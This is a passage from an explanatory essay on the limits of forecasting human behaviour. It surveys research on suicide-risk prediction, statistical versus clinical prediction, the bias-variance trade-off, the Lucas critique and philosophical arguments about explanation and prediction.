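Mischel did not conclude that individuals are erratic. He and his colleagues later watched children at another summer camp for many hours and found stable patterns in how each child's behaviour changed with the situation. One child might be unusually aggressive when other children approached him to play, but less aggressive than most when an adult told him off. Another might show the reverse. The two would look alike on average, but a forecaster who knew their patterns could tell them apart. Learning these patterns takes a lot of observation, though, and Mischel accepts that much of the remaining variation is random.

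### Suicide

Rare acts are especially hard to forecast for individuals. In *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (2017), Joseph Franklin, Jessica Ribeiro and colleagues pooled 365 studies from the previous 50 years. They found that prediction was only slightly better than chance and had not improved over that period.

In a summary for other psychologists, Franklin and Ribeiro write that random guessing is about 50% accurate and that no known risk factor is much more than 60% accurate. These figures make sense as a measure of how well a factor ranks people by risk, but they can't be the share of correct forecasts, because suicide attempts are so rare. Given one person who later attempts suicide and one who does not, a risk factor with a score of 60% ranks the first person as higher risk 60% of the time.

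Most of the pooled studies had tested risk factors one at a time, over periods of about ten years. Franklin and Ribeiro hoped that machine learning would do better by combining hundreds of factors, and cited one of their own studies, in which accuracy was about 90%.

Later results have been disappointing. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 machine-learning studies and found that the models predicted no better than older risk questionnaires. In studies that covered whole groups of patients, the models flagged 45% of those who died by suicide and wrongly flagged about 5% of the others. About 0.7% of the people in these groups died by suicide in a year. Among 100,000 such people, 700 would die by suicide, and the models would flag 315 of them. The models would also flag 4,965 of the others, so only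 about 6% of the people flagged would die by suicide.

Spittal and his co-authors warn that some studies make prediction look easier than it is. In a case-control study, researchers select one group of people who have harmed themselves and another who have not, so they decide how common the outcome is in their sample. In the study that Franklin and Ribeiro cited, 63% of the patients had attempted suicide. A prediction that someone will attempt suicide is far more likely to be right in a sample like that than in an ordinary clinic.

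Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, are more hopeful. They reviewed 167 models and identified five that performed well on new groups of patients. But researchers had tested only 8% of the models on new groups, and nearly all the studies had a high risk of bias.

The two reviews disagree partly because they use different measures. Seyedsalehi and colleagues judge a model by how well it ranks people by risk and whether the risks it predicts match the actual rates. Spittal and colleagues put more weight on how many deaths a model misses and how many of its warnings are false. When an outcome is rare, a model can rank people well and still give mostly false warnings. Warnings are more reliable when the outcome is common. About 16% of people who leave hospital after treatment for self-harm harm themselves again within a year, and Spittal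 and colleagues calculate that a model of typical accuracy would be correct for 53% to 66% of the people it flagged.

### Why reasons may not obey strict laws

Better data might improve any of these forecasts, but the philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *Mental Events* (1970) that forecasts based on people's beliefs and desires could never be exact, however good the data.

Davidson accepted that mental events cause physical ones, as when Maria's decision to vote for the Greens causes her hand to mark a ballot paper. He also held that whenever one event causes another, a strict law, one without exceptions, covers them. Yet he denied that any strict law connects decisions, beliefs or desires with actions. He reconciled these claims by arguing that every mental event is also a physical event. A strict law of physics may connect Maria's decision to the movement of her hand when we describe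 the decision as an event in her brain, but no strict law applies when we describe it as a decision to vote for the Greens.

Davidson's reason was the way we work out what people think. If Maria said she wanted the Greens to win and then voted for another party, we would look for a belief that made sense of her vote, perhaps that the Greens had no chance in her district, rather than conclude that a law of psychology had failed. Finding that belief might lead us to revise what we thought about her other beliefs. Davidson held that we can't attribute beliefs and desires to people without treating them as largely consistent and reasonable. Physicists don't have to assume this about the things they describe. We are therefore always ready to revise our account of someone's reasons in light of what they do next, and Davidson concluded that no exact law could link reasons to actions.

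The argument does not show that people are hard to predict in practice. Davidson agreed that rough generalisations about reasons and actions are useful, and nothing he wrote limits how accurate they can be. Jerry Fodor argued in *Special Sciences* (1974) that generalisations outside basic physics typically have exceptions, and sciences such as geology make forecasts anyway. In the Dutch survey, people's stated intentions predicted births fairly well without any strict law connecting the two. Davidson also left open whether someone could forecast Maria's movements exactly from the physics of her brain, or find laws about behaviour that don't mention reasons, as the behaviourists tried to do.

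### People who set out to defy a forecast

The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) that some people would be unpredictable even if strict laws governed everything they did. Suppose Maria cares more about proving a forecaster wrong than about an election. She stays at home if he tells her that she will vote, and votes if he tells her that she will stay at home, so neither forecast can come true once she has heard it.

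The forecaster could avoid this by keeping his forecast secret. Scriven replied that Maria might have the same facts, laws and computing power as the forecaster. She could then work out the forecast and do the opposite.

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Richardson found a flaw in this argument. Scriven had assumed that Maria and the forecaster could both finish their calculations. But the forecaster has to reproduce Maria's calculation to predict what she will do, and she has to reproduce his to defy the prediction. If reproducing a calculation takes more steps than the calculation itself, then Maria needs more than a million steps to reproduce a million-step forecast, but the forecaster needs more steps than she does. A forecaster could have enough time to predict a given Maria, and a Maria could have enough time to defy a given forecaster, but it doesn't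 follow that both could have enough time against each other.

The problem with announced forecasts remains, but it doesn't depend on human freedom. An engineer could wire a lamp to switch on whenever someone types "off" and off whenever someone types "on". Nobody could type a correct forecast into it, but anyone who knew the wiring and what someone else was about to type could predict what the lamp would do. In the same way, a friend who overhears the forecaster tell Maria that she will vote can safely predict that she won't.

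### Public forecasts that allow for their own effects

Announced forecasts can change behaviour even when nobody is trying to defy them. The sociologist Robert Merton popularised the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, with the example of a sound bank that collapses because its customers hear that it is about to collapse and withdraw their money. Forecasts can also be self-defeating. If a radio station forecasts heavy traffic, enough drivers may stay at home to keep the roads clear.

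A public forecast can be accurate even if people react to it, because the forecaster can allow for the reaction. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed this in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954).

Take an election in which 30% of people always vote and 20% never do. The other 50% vote only if they expect turnout to be low enough for their vote to matter. Each of them has a personal limit, and these limits are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. If the forecaster announces a turnout of f, everyone in this group whose limit is above f will vote. The actual turnout is then:

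0.3 + 0.5 × (1 − f) = 0.8 − 0.5f

If the forecaster announces a turnout of 80%, only 40% vote, and if she announces 40%, 60% vote. To find a forecast that will come true, she sets the announced turnout, f, equal to the actual turnout, 0.8 − 0.5f. This gives 1.5f = 0.8, so f ≈ 0.533, and if she announces 53.3%, that share will vote.

An accurate public forecast always exists if turnout responds continuously to the announcement, never jumping as the announced figure gradually changes. Turnout can't be below 0 or above 100%, so it must be at least as high as an announcement of 0 and at least as low as an announcement of 100%. If neither of those forecasts is accurate, turnout goes from above the announced figure to below it as the announcement rises from 0 to 100%. Because turnout never jumps, it must equal the announced figure somewhere in between. Herbert Simon proved a similar result for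 election forecasts in the same year.

If turnout does jump, there may be no such forecast. For example, if 70% vote whenever the announced figure is below 60%, and 50% vote otherwise, every announcement will be wrong. Maria's defiance is a jump too, because she either votes or doesn't. In a large electorate, people change their minds at different announced figures, so the individual jumps add up to an almost smooth response. A forecaster might therefore announce the turnout of a whole city correctly even if many of its voters would defy a forecast about themselves.

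The result has two limits. First, several different forecasts might each come true if announced. In Merton's example, a forecast that few customers will withdraw their money could prove accurate, and so could a forecast that nearly all will, so the forecaster's choice of announcement would help decide whether the bank survives. Second, she has to know how people will respond to each announcement. She can't learn this from past turnout figures if nobody has published a forecast before, because publishing one is itself an intervention.

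### Machines that guessed people's choices

In the early 1950s, David Hagelbarger of Bell Laboratories in the United States built a machine to play against people who were trying to be unpredictable. His colleague Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, then built a simpler version. In each round the player chose one of two options, such as left or right, and the machine guessed which. The machine won the round if it guessed correctly, and otherwise the player won. A player who chose by tossing a coin would win half the rounds in the long run, whatever the machine did.

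Shannon described his machine's method in a 1953 memorandum, *A Mind-Reading (?) Machine*. The machine recorded whether the player had won the round before last, whether the player had then repeated or switched their choice, and whether they had won the latest round. For each of the eight possible combinations, it stored what the player had done next on the last two occasions. If the player had repeated their choice both times, or switched both times, the machine predicted the same again. Otherwise it chose at random.

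For example, suppose a player chooses left and loses, then switches to right and wins. The last two times this happened, the player stayed with the winning side, so the machine predicts that the player will choose right again.

Hagelbarger's machine won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds against people, or 53.3%. A machine guessing at random would have less than one chance in a billion of doing so well. Shannon's machine also beat people, and when the two machines played each other, Shannon's won by about 55 rounds to 45.

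These results show that people fall into habits even when they try to avoid them. But Hagelbarger's machine still guessed wrong in almost 47% of rounds, so the players' choices were nearly as unpredictable as coin tosses.

A player who knew how Shannon's machine worked, and could remember what it had stored for all eight situations, could win three-quarters of the rounds. Whenever the machine was about to bet on a habit, the player would do the opposite and win. This would break the habit, so the next time the same situation arose the machine would guess at random and the player would win half the time. In that round the player would repeat their last response to the situation, creating a new habit for the machine to bet on. Few people could keep track of all this while playing, so the machine could beat them without any theory of why they formed habits.

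## The view that forecasting should come first

Some economists, statisticians and psychologists think that a science of behaviour, like Shannon's machine, should often start with whatever forecasts best, and that researchers can ask later why it works. Their argument has three premises:

1. Decisions about people depend on what those people will do.
2. Anyone can score a forecast against what happens, but often nobody can score a story about causes.
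3. A false model can forecast better than a true one.

They conclude that when researchers have to choose, they should usually prefer the model that forecasts best, even if it gets the mechanism wrong.

The first premise is easy to accept when, for example, a school has ten places in a tutoring class and wants to know which pupils will otherwise fail. A correct list is useful even if nobody knows why they would fail. Therapists sometimes object that they want to change behaviour, not forecast it. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, the psychologists Grove and Meehl (1996) reply that anyone who chooses a treatment is relying on a prediction that it will help. That is true, but those who put explanation first say that predicting the effect of an intervention requires knowledge of causes.

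The second premise needs the word "often" because a randomised experiment can show that a claim about causes is wrong. But a psychologist who says that a boy steals because he wants attention can fit this explanation to almost anything he does next, whereas a forecast that he will steal again within a year can turn out wrong.

The third premise is the surprising one, and it has the longest history.

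### The billiard player

In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), Milton Friedman argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by how realistic its assumptions are. His example was predicting the shots of an expert billiard player. A forecaster could do very well by assuming that the player measures every angle by eye and quickly calculates each shot from the formulas of mechanics. No player does this, but the assumption works because a player who couldn't reach nearly the same result some other way wouldn't be an expert.

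Friedman added that asking the player how he does it would be no use, because he might answer that he just figures it out and also rubs a rabbit's foot to make sure. Friedman thought the same of businessmen who deny working out the most profitable price. If they set prices as though they had worked it out, the theory predicts well, whatever they say about their methods.

The example supports less than it may seem to. The forecaster is wrong about what goes on in the player's head, but right about how billiard balls move and what the player is trying to do. The forecasts would fail without that knowledge. They would also fail for a beginner, who has the same aim but lacks the skill to achieve it.

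Philosophers and economists still disagree about what Friedman meant. A critic writing for Mises Wire reads him as saying that only accurate predictions matter. The critic complains that Friedman's only objection to the phlogiston theory, which held that burning things release a special substance, could then be that it predicted badly. That may be a sufficient objection, since metals get heavier when they burn. Hoyningen-Huene (2017), in *Revisiting Friedman's F53*, argues that readers have seriously misunderstood the essay and that several of its statements don't fit any of the usual interpretations.

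### Two cultures of statistics

Friedman wanted economists to have theories, even unrealistic ones, but the statistician Leo Breiman was willing to start without one. In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), he divided his profession into two cultures. By his estimate, about 98% of statisticians assumed that a certain kind of equation had produced their data, then estimated the numbers in the equation and drew conclusions from them. The other 2% treated the process that produced the data as unknown and looked for any procedure that gave accurate predictions on test data.

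Breiman objected that most statisticians drew conclusions about their equation, which applied to the world only if the equation resembled it. They seldom checked this well. He also noted that very different equations can fit the same data equally well. A researcher looking for the best five predictors out of 30 has about 140,000 sets to choose from, and many may have errors within 1% of the lowest. Each set leads to a different conclusion about which variables matter. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

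Breiman's own preferred method, the random forest, is built from decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, which anyone can follow. A random forest combines a hundred or so trees, each built with some randomness, and picks the result that most of them predict. Nobody can easily follow how the forest reaches a result, but it is usually more accurate than a single tree. In recognising letters of the alphabet, a single tree made errors in 12.4% of test cases and a forest in 3.4%. For diabetes, however, the forest reduced errors only from 25.3% to 24.2%. Breiman advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand the model.

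His consulting projects show that knowledge of causes can still help. He built a decision tree to detect chlorine in chemical compounds from the weights of the fragments they break into. He first researched the traces that chlorine leaves and designed the tree's 1,500 possible questions around them, and the tree was right about 95% of the time. An attempt to forecast ozone levels in Los Angeles from more than 450 weather variables failed because it gave too many false alarms.

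In a published *Comment*, the statistician David Cox called Breiman's picture of mainstream statistics partly a caricature, but one with enough truth to be useful. Complex methods have so far brought modest gains in predicting people's lives. In the Fragile Families Challenge, a regression with four variables did almost as well as the best entries.

### Why a false model can forecast better

Suppose a researcher builds the same kind of model many times, each time from a new sample of people. The model's forecasts for a given person will differ from sample to sample. Their average may also miss the correct value, and statisticians call the size of that miss the bias. The spread of the forecasts around their own average is the variance. There is also noise, the part of the outcome that the model's predictors could not account for even with perfect weights. The three add up:

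expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Yarkoni and Westfall give the extreme example of a psychologist who assigns everyone on Earth the same extraversion score. These forecasts have no variance, because they don't depend on the data, but they may have a large bias. Adding real causes to a model usually reduces its bias but adds variance, because the researcher has to estimate the effect of each cause from a limited sample.

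For example, suppose that sleep has a small effect on exercise, so that someone who sleeps one standard deviation more than average exercises 0.1 units more, apart from noise. A model that ignores sleep is false, and its prediction for this person will be off by 0.1 before noise is counted. Averaged over everyone, leaving sleep out adds 0.1², or 0.01, to the squared error, while noise with a variance of 1 adds 1.

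A second researcher correctly includes sleep, but estimates its effect from only 50 people. The estimate has a variance of about 1/50, or 0.02, so it is typically off by about 0.14, which is more than the effect. About a quarter of the time, the researcher would conclude that sleep reduces exercise.

| Model | Squared bias | Variance | Noise | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores sleep | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 1.01 |
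| Estimates the effect from 50 people | 0 | 0.02 | 1 | 1.02 |
| Uses one-third of that estimate | 0.0044 | 0.0022 | 1 | 1.0067 |
| Estimates the effect from 200 people | 0 | 0.005 | 1 | 1.005 |

The false model forecasts better until the sample reaches about 100 people, when the variance falls to 0.01. That threshold would be about 11 people with a stronger effect of 0.3, and about 400 with a weaker effect of 0.05.

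The third row of the table shows a compromise called regularisation, which shrinks estimates towards zero. With 50 people, it beats both simpler options. One-third is the best fraction here, but finding it required knowing the true effect. In practice, researchers try different amounts of shrinkage and keep the one that works best in cross-validation.

The differences in the table are small because they involve only one predictor. In a model with dozens of weak predictors, each one adds a similar amount of error to the forecast, so a regression with 20 predictors and 50 people can forecast worse than guessing the average.

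So the third premise is correct, but only when data are scarce. A researcher who already knew that the effect was 0.1 would have an expected error of exactly 1 and beat every model in the table. With 6 million people, as in the Dutch registers, there would be almost no reason to leave out a real effect of this size.

### Yarkoni and Westfall's case

Yarkoni and Westfall think psychologists have to choose between explaining and predicting, because their samples have usually been small and the effects they study weak. They argue that psychology is full of intricate theories of mechanism that forecast behaviour poorly, or whose forecasts nobody has checked. They also point to the many published results that other researchers failed to replicate.

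Yarkoni and Westfall blame much of this failure on p-hacking, which means trying several analyses and reporting the one that gives the best result. Psychologists usually call a result statistically significant if one at least as strong would occur less than 5% of the time when no real effect exists. But if a researcher tries ten independent analyses of an effect that isn't there, the chance that at least one will be significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. She might measure a second outcome, exclude some participants, or keep recruiting people until the result is significant. In a survey they cite, 56% of psychologists admitted to this last practice, and 46% admitted to reporting only studies that had "worked".

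Yarkoni and Westfall describe p-hacking as a kind of overfitting in which the researcher fits the choice of analysis, not just the model's weights, to chance features of one sample. It is harder to detect than ordinary overfitting because readers can't count the analyses a researcher abandoned the way they can count the predictors in a published model.

In genetics, for example, small studies in the mid-1990s reported single gene variants that accounted for 3% to 7% of the variation in important traits. Later studies, often with more than 10,000 people, found tiny effects or none. Yarkoni and Westfall conclude that the effects were never large.

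They recommend three habits from machine learning: large samples, cross-validation and regularisation. Cross-validation protects against p-hacking only if the researcher repeats every choice of method inside each round. Otherwise, data from the people held back for testing has already influenced those choices. The safest course is to set some data aside and not look at it until the analysis is finished.

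They also want psychologists to ask more questions that are about prediction from the start. In one study they admire, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel used the pages that 58,000 Facebook users had "liked" to predict their personality scores. An older kind of study might have shown only that outgoing people like certain pages, but this one measured how well all of a person's likes together predicted each trait. The correlations between predicted and actual scores ranged from 0.29 for conscientiousness to 0.43 for openness to experience, which means the likes accounted for between about 8% and 18% of the variation in these traits.

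Despite their paper's title, Yarkoni and Westfall want psychologists to keep seeking explanations and shift only some of their effort towards forecasting. They accept that large randomised experiments are the best way to learn about causes. Outside applied work, they value prediction because they expect it to improve explanations in the long run. Theories that capture something real should survive tests on new data, while overfitted ones should fail. Scoring predictions in the same way would also let psychologists compare very different theories on the same data.

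The philosopher Ed Erwin, commenting on the Association for Psychological Science's *Making the Case for Prediction Over Explanation*, objected that a successful forecast does not confirm a theory unless researchers have ruled out equally credible rivals that make the same forecast. Breiman's 140,000 sets of predictors show how many rivals there can be. Researchers can therefore use forecasts to eliminate bad theories, which would be a gain for psychology, but they can't choose among the remaining theories by forecasting alone.

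### Experts against simple formulas

The oldest evidence in psychology for putting forecasts first comes from comparisons of experts with formulas. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men released on parole from three Illinois prisons. He took 21 facts about each man, such as his age and type of crime, and counted how many were favourable. Prison psychiatrists also predicted how the men would do.

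Paul Meehl compared the results in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes at length. When two of the psychiatrists predicted success, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 76% for the count. When they predicted failure, they were right only 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 69% for the count. The psychiatrists could also decline to judge doubtful cases, while the count covered everyone.

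In another study, Theodore Sarbin had counsellors predict the first-term grades of 162 students at the University of Minnesota. The counsellors interviewed each student and had test scores, a personality inventory and an eight-page questionnaire. A clerk predicted the same grades using an equation with only two predictors, the student's rank at school and score on an aptitude test. For women, the counsellors' predictions correlated 0.69 with the actual grades and the equation's 0.70. For men, the figures were 0.35 and 0.45, though with only 73 men that gap could easily be due to chance.

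Meehl found 16 to 20 such studies, depending on how strictly he chose them. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the experts or more accurate. He was cautious about generalising, because nearly all the studies predicted success in education or training, reoffending, or recovery from severe mental illness.

Grove and Meehl later reported on 136 studies comparing formulas with experts, with outcomes ranging from medical diagnoses to business failures. They counted one method as better only if the difference was clear, such as 60% accuracy against 50%. Formulas did better in 64 studies, experts did better in 8, and the two were roughly equal in the other 64. In most of the studies, the experts had more information than the formula. The experts' training and experience made little difference to how well they did.

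*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that a 2006 analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues had similar results. Of 48 comparisons, 52% favoured formulas, 10% favoured experts and 38% were about equal. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen and colleagues, 2025) pooled 31 studies containing 45,673 judgments of whether people would offend, and again found that formal tools predicted better than unaided judgment.

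However, a formula can predict better than an expert and still be inaccurate. According to an overview from Palo Alto University, an average of 41% of the people rated high risk by tools that predict violence went on to commit a violent offence.

Recht argues that the way researchers score the contest almost guarantees that the formulas win. If 100 prisoners look identical on paper and 70 of them will stay out of trouble, a formula must make the same prediction for all of them. It predicts that everyone will stay out of trouble and is right 70 times. A psychiatrist who picks 30 of them at random and predicts that they will get into trouble will be right only about 58 times. To beat the formula, he must be right about more than half of the prisoners he picks.

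Sometimes an expert can do this. In Meehl's example, a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this week he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will sensibly ignore the 90%. Meehl accepted this, but replied that we can count how often experts are right when they claim to have spotted such an exception, and use that record to decide whether to trust them.

The contests also illustrate the third premise. Burgess's count gave all 21 facts equal weight, which can't have been correct, but it could not overfit because it had no weights to estimate. Grove and Meehl cite a large body of work in which equal weights do remarkably well, although carefully estimated weights did better on average in their 136 studies.

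Knowing the causes of behaviour may still help to forecast it. The psychiatrists and counsellors combined facts in their heads, often guided by untested theories, so their poorer results are evidence against trusting an expert's impression of an individual. None of the methods compared used a well-tested theory of why people reoffend.

### What the argument assumes

A formula built from past cases works only if future cases resemble them. Breiman acknowledged that the theory behind his methods assumes all the data come from one unchanging source. Recht warns that people often change faster than anyone updates the formulas. Technology companies constantly retrain their models for this reason. Some medical risk scores, however, stay the same for decades even though they become ineffective within years.

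Grove and Meehl have a good answer when the change is small. If a formula is 20% more accurate than clinicians elsewhere and loses 10% in a new clinic, it will probably still beat the clinicians there. The clinicians' experience may also come from other places and times. But this answer works only if the formula keeps some of its advantage, and a large enough change could remove all of it. The same doubt applies to Centaur, a recent language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments.

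The argument also assumes that forecasters can see their errors. Grove and Meehl suggest that a clinic can test a formula by having a clerk tally its hits and misses over a few hundred cases. That would work well for students' grades but less well for parole, because a board that keeps a man in prison never learns whether he would have stayed out of trouble. It would hardly work at all for suicide, because at the rate of 0.7% a year in the studies that Spittal and colleagues pooled, only about two of 300 patients would die by suicide in a year.

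Finally, people must be able to survive the errors they learn from. A college that misjudges an applicant can do better next year, but a government that wants to forecast whether a rival will start a nuclear war has no series of such wars to test its forecasts against, and collecting one would be catastrophic.

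## The view that explanation should come first

A government can't test its forecasts about nuclear war against a series of such wars, so it needs another reason to trust them. People who put explanation first think that knowledge of causes can provide one. They can accept that a false model sometimes forecasts better than a true one while conditions stay the same, but they worry about what happens when conditions change, especially when someone changes them on purpose.

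### One form for both

For a time, many philosophers thought that nobody had to choose between explanation and prediction. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, held that explaining an event and predicting it have the same logical form, a claim that became known as the symmetry thesis. In one of their examples, someone plunges a thermometer into hot water, and the mercury drops briefly before it rises. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than the glass. We can deduce this drop and rise from the conditions (a glass tube, mercury, hot water) and the laws of heat and expansion. The deduction explains the event if we have already seen it, and predicts it if we haven't.

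Hempel and Oppenheim considered an explanation of an event fully adequate only if someone who had known it beforehand could have used it to predict the event. Saying that a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed falls short of this standard, since nobody could have forecast the accident from that information alone. Most everyday explanations of what people do would fail for the same reason.

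Critics soon found predictions that explain nothing. Douglas, in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, gives the example of a falling barometer, which lets us predict rain. The barometer doesn't explain the rain, because a drop in air pressure comes before both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of John Jones, who takes birth-control pills. No man who takes them becomes pregnant, so we can predict with certainty that Jones won't, but the pills are not the reason.

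Other critics looked for explanations that could not have been predictions. Michael Scriven argued in 1959 that biologists can explain why a species survived but could not have forecast its survival, because that depends on future changes in the environment. Hempel and Oppenheim could reply that a biologist who had known about those changes beforehand might have predicted the outcome. Winther (2009), in *Prediction in Selectionist Evolutionary Theory*, answers Scriven's side more directly by arguing that the theory of natural selection has made risky predictions that proved correct. One of his two cases is parallel evolution in the bacterium *E. coli*.

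Causes that usually fail to produce their effect are a harder problem for the symmetry thesis. Suppose 20% of patients with a throat infection recover quickly if they take penicillin, and fewer do without it. The best forecast for any treated patient is that she won't recover quickly. The philosopher Wesley Salmon held that if she does, the penicillin and the 20% chance can still explain her recovery. Someone who thinks everything follows strict laws will answer that this explanation is incomplete, because an unrecorded condition separated her from the 80% who don't recover quickly. The thesis can be defended this way if such a condition always exists, but not if some outcomes are truly random.

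### Acting on a forecast

The same encyclopedia's *Causation and Manipulability* describes it as common sense that if one thing causes another, changing the first in the right way should change the second. A barometer's reading helps predict rain but fails this test, because holding the needle in place won't keep the rain away. If a model has learned only from observed differences, we can't tell from it which of its predictors would pass.

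In a hypothetical school of 200 pupils, half are motivated. Most of the motivated pupils keep a revision diary and most of the others don't. Motivated pupils have a 90% chance of passing their exam and the others have a 20% chance, whether or not they keep a diary.

| Pupils | Keep a diary | Of these, pass | Keep no diary | Of these, pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 motivated | 90 | 81 | 10 | 9 |
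| 100 unmotivated | 10 | 2 | 90 | 18 |
| All 200 | 100 | 83 | 100 | 27 |

Diaries are a strong predictor here. A forecaster who knows nothing about motivation could predict that pupils with diaries will pass and the rest will fail, and would be right about 156 of the 200 pupils, or 78%. Predicting that everyone will pass would be right only 55% of the time. The diary rule would also do well in an out-of-sample test on next year's pupils.

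The head teacher then makes every pupil keep a diary. If 83% of diary keepers pass, the school should expect 166 passes. It gets 110, exactly as before, because the diaries have no effect. Computer scientists and statisticians often write the difference like this:

P(pass | diary) = 0.83

P(pass | do(diary)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55

The first line gives the chance that a pupil we find keeping a diary will pass. The "do" in the second line means someone has made the pupil keep one. The new policy also makes diaries useless for forecasting, much as the council's gift did to running shoes.

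The school could have avoided the mistake by first giving diaries to randomly chosen pupils. It could also have compared pupils who were equally motivated, but that works only if nothing besides motivation affects both diary-keeping and exam results. The school couldn't establish this from records of diaries and results, so it would have to rely on some idea of what causes what.

A predictive model can also miss a real effect. Suppose the school tutors its weakest pupils and raises their chance of passing from 35% to 55%, the same as everyone else's. Tutored and untutored pupils then pass equally often, so data on who had a tutor would not, by itself, help a model predict who passes. Yet if the school cancelled the tutoring, 20 more in every 100 of the tutored pupils would fail.

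Douglas recounts a real puzzle of this kind from the philosopher Peter Lipton. Air force pilots always seemed to do worse after praise and better after criticism. An unusually good flight is partly luck, so the next one will probably be worse whatever the instructor says. Likewise, the flight after an unusually bad one will probably be better. An instructor could forecast this pattern accurately for years while wrongly believing that praise did harm.

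Forecasts can be useful even when they rest on measurements of something that does not cause the outcome. Bzdok and Ioannidis (2019), in *Exploration, inference and prediction in neuroscience and biomedicine*, point out that brain scans pick up nerve activity only indirectly, yet researchers have used them to predict how prone people are to lapses of attention. They add that even a correct forecast helps patients only if an effective treatment exists. Without one, predicting Alzheimer's disease years in advance would do little for people who will develop it.

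A model with no theory of motivation could still learn that handing out diaries achieves nothing if many schools had already handed them out at random and kept records. The argument from intervention rules out only learning an action's effect by comparing people who happened to differ. Predicting the effect requires that someone has tried the action or knows enough about causes to work it out.

### People who adjust to a new policy

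In the school, motivation stayed the same when the head teacher intervened. But people may also change how they make decisions once they know about a policy. The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that this made the leading statistical models of the economy useless for comparing policies. The models' equations summarised how people had behaved under past policies, but people's decisions depend partly on what they expect the government to do. Lucas still praised the models' short-term forecasts.

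One of his examples concerns inflation. The models implied that a government could keep output higher, and unemployment lower, by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas supposed that a seller who sees the price of her own product rise can't tell at first whether all prices are rising. She treats part of the rise as extra demand for what she sells and produces more. Output therefore depends on how far inflation exceeds what sellers expected:

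output above its normal level = c × (inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose c is 0.5 and sellers expect inflation of 2%. Output is 1% above normal in years when inflation reaches 4%, and 1% below normal in years when it falls to 0%. An economist who studied those years would find a dependable link between inflation and output. If the government then holds inflation at 4%, output rises to 1% above normal, but the gain disappears once sellers expect 4%.

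Another example shows how large the errors might be. Governments sometimes offer firms a tax credit for buying equipment, to persuade them to invest during a slump. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such credits by treating them as permanent. The table shows what a year's use of a 100-dollar machine costs a firm with a 10% credit, leaving out taxes on profits. It assumes, as Lucas did, that the machine loses 15% of its value in a year and that money costs 14% a year.

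| Policy | Price paid | Interest | Value after a year | Cost of a year's use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credit | 100 | 14 | 85 | 29 |
| Permanent credit | 90 | 12.60 | 76.50 | 26.10 |
| Credit every other year: a year with it | 90 | 12.60 | 85 | 17.60 |
| Credit every other year: a year without it | 100 | 14 | 76.50 | 37.50 |

A permanent credit lowers the price of used machines as well as new ones, so it saves the firm only 2.90 dollars a year. If the credit comes and goes, a firm that buys in a year with the credit gets the discount and still owns a machine that will be worth the full used price, while a firm that buys in a year without it pays full price and its machine then loses extra value. The difference between the two years is 19.90 dollars, nearly seven times the saving from a permanent credit. In Lucas's model, the effect on investment grows in the same proportion. For a credit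 that lasts one year on average, after gaps averaging five years, he calculated a ratio of about 4.5. He added that the true ratio would probably be somewhat smaller, because his calculation assumed that firms adjust fully within a year.

Lucas also explained how models with unstable equations could forecast well. The forecasters kept revising the equations, rarely used data from before 1947, and adjusted their forecasts to offset recent errors. These methods work while people's habits change slowly, but they don't show how people will respond to a policy they have never experienced.

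Lucas's argument shows that patterns fitted to past data can stop holding, but it doesn't measure how often they do. His examples assume that people have accurate expectations, and people who never notice a new policy may carry on as before. The proposed solution also depends on having the right theory of how people decide. Lucas thought that nobody could forecast the effects of arbitrary policies that governments don't announce. He was more hopeful about policies that follow a rule everyone understands, and concluded that if governments want to forecast how citizens will respond, they must share their plans with them.

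### Reading causes off a forecasting model

Even researchers who never intervene can go wrong by treating a model built to forecast as an explanation. Del Giudice calls this the prediction-explanation fallacy. It happens when researchers forget what the model's builders gave up to make it accurate.

Model builders often give up correct estimates of individual effects. Regularisation, for example, deliberately shrinks them. One popular version, the LASSO, sets many weights to zero, which amounts to assuming that most predictors have no effect. It often forecasts well even when that assumption is false. In 2019, Luo and colleagues used a method with a similar assumption to tell men's brains from women's by the shape of the outer layer, with 97% accuracy. They then mapped the regions the model relied on and concluded that the main differences lay in two lobes of the brain. Del Giudice objects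 that they never considered how the method might have distorted the map. A method that assumes only a few regions matter will tend to pick out only a few, even if the real differences are widespread.

A large neural network can avoid this bias by having more adjustable numbers than data points to fit. It may then represent the real relationships quite accurately, but in a form too complicated for anyone to read easily.

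Equally accurate models can also differ in which predictors matter most, as Breiman had warned. In 2021, Sanchis-Segura and colleagues trained five types of model to tell men from women by the volumes of different brain regions. All five were right 86% to 90% of the time, and their scores for the same person were usually similar, with an average correlation of 0.87. But the regions that contributed most differed substantially from model to model. The researchers took this as evidence against the idea of a typical male and a typical female brain.

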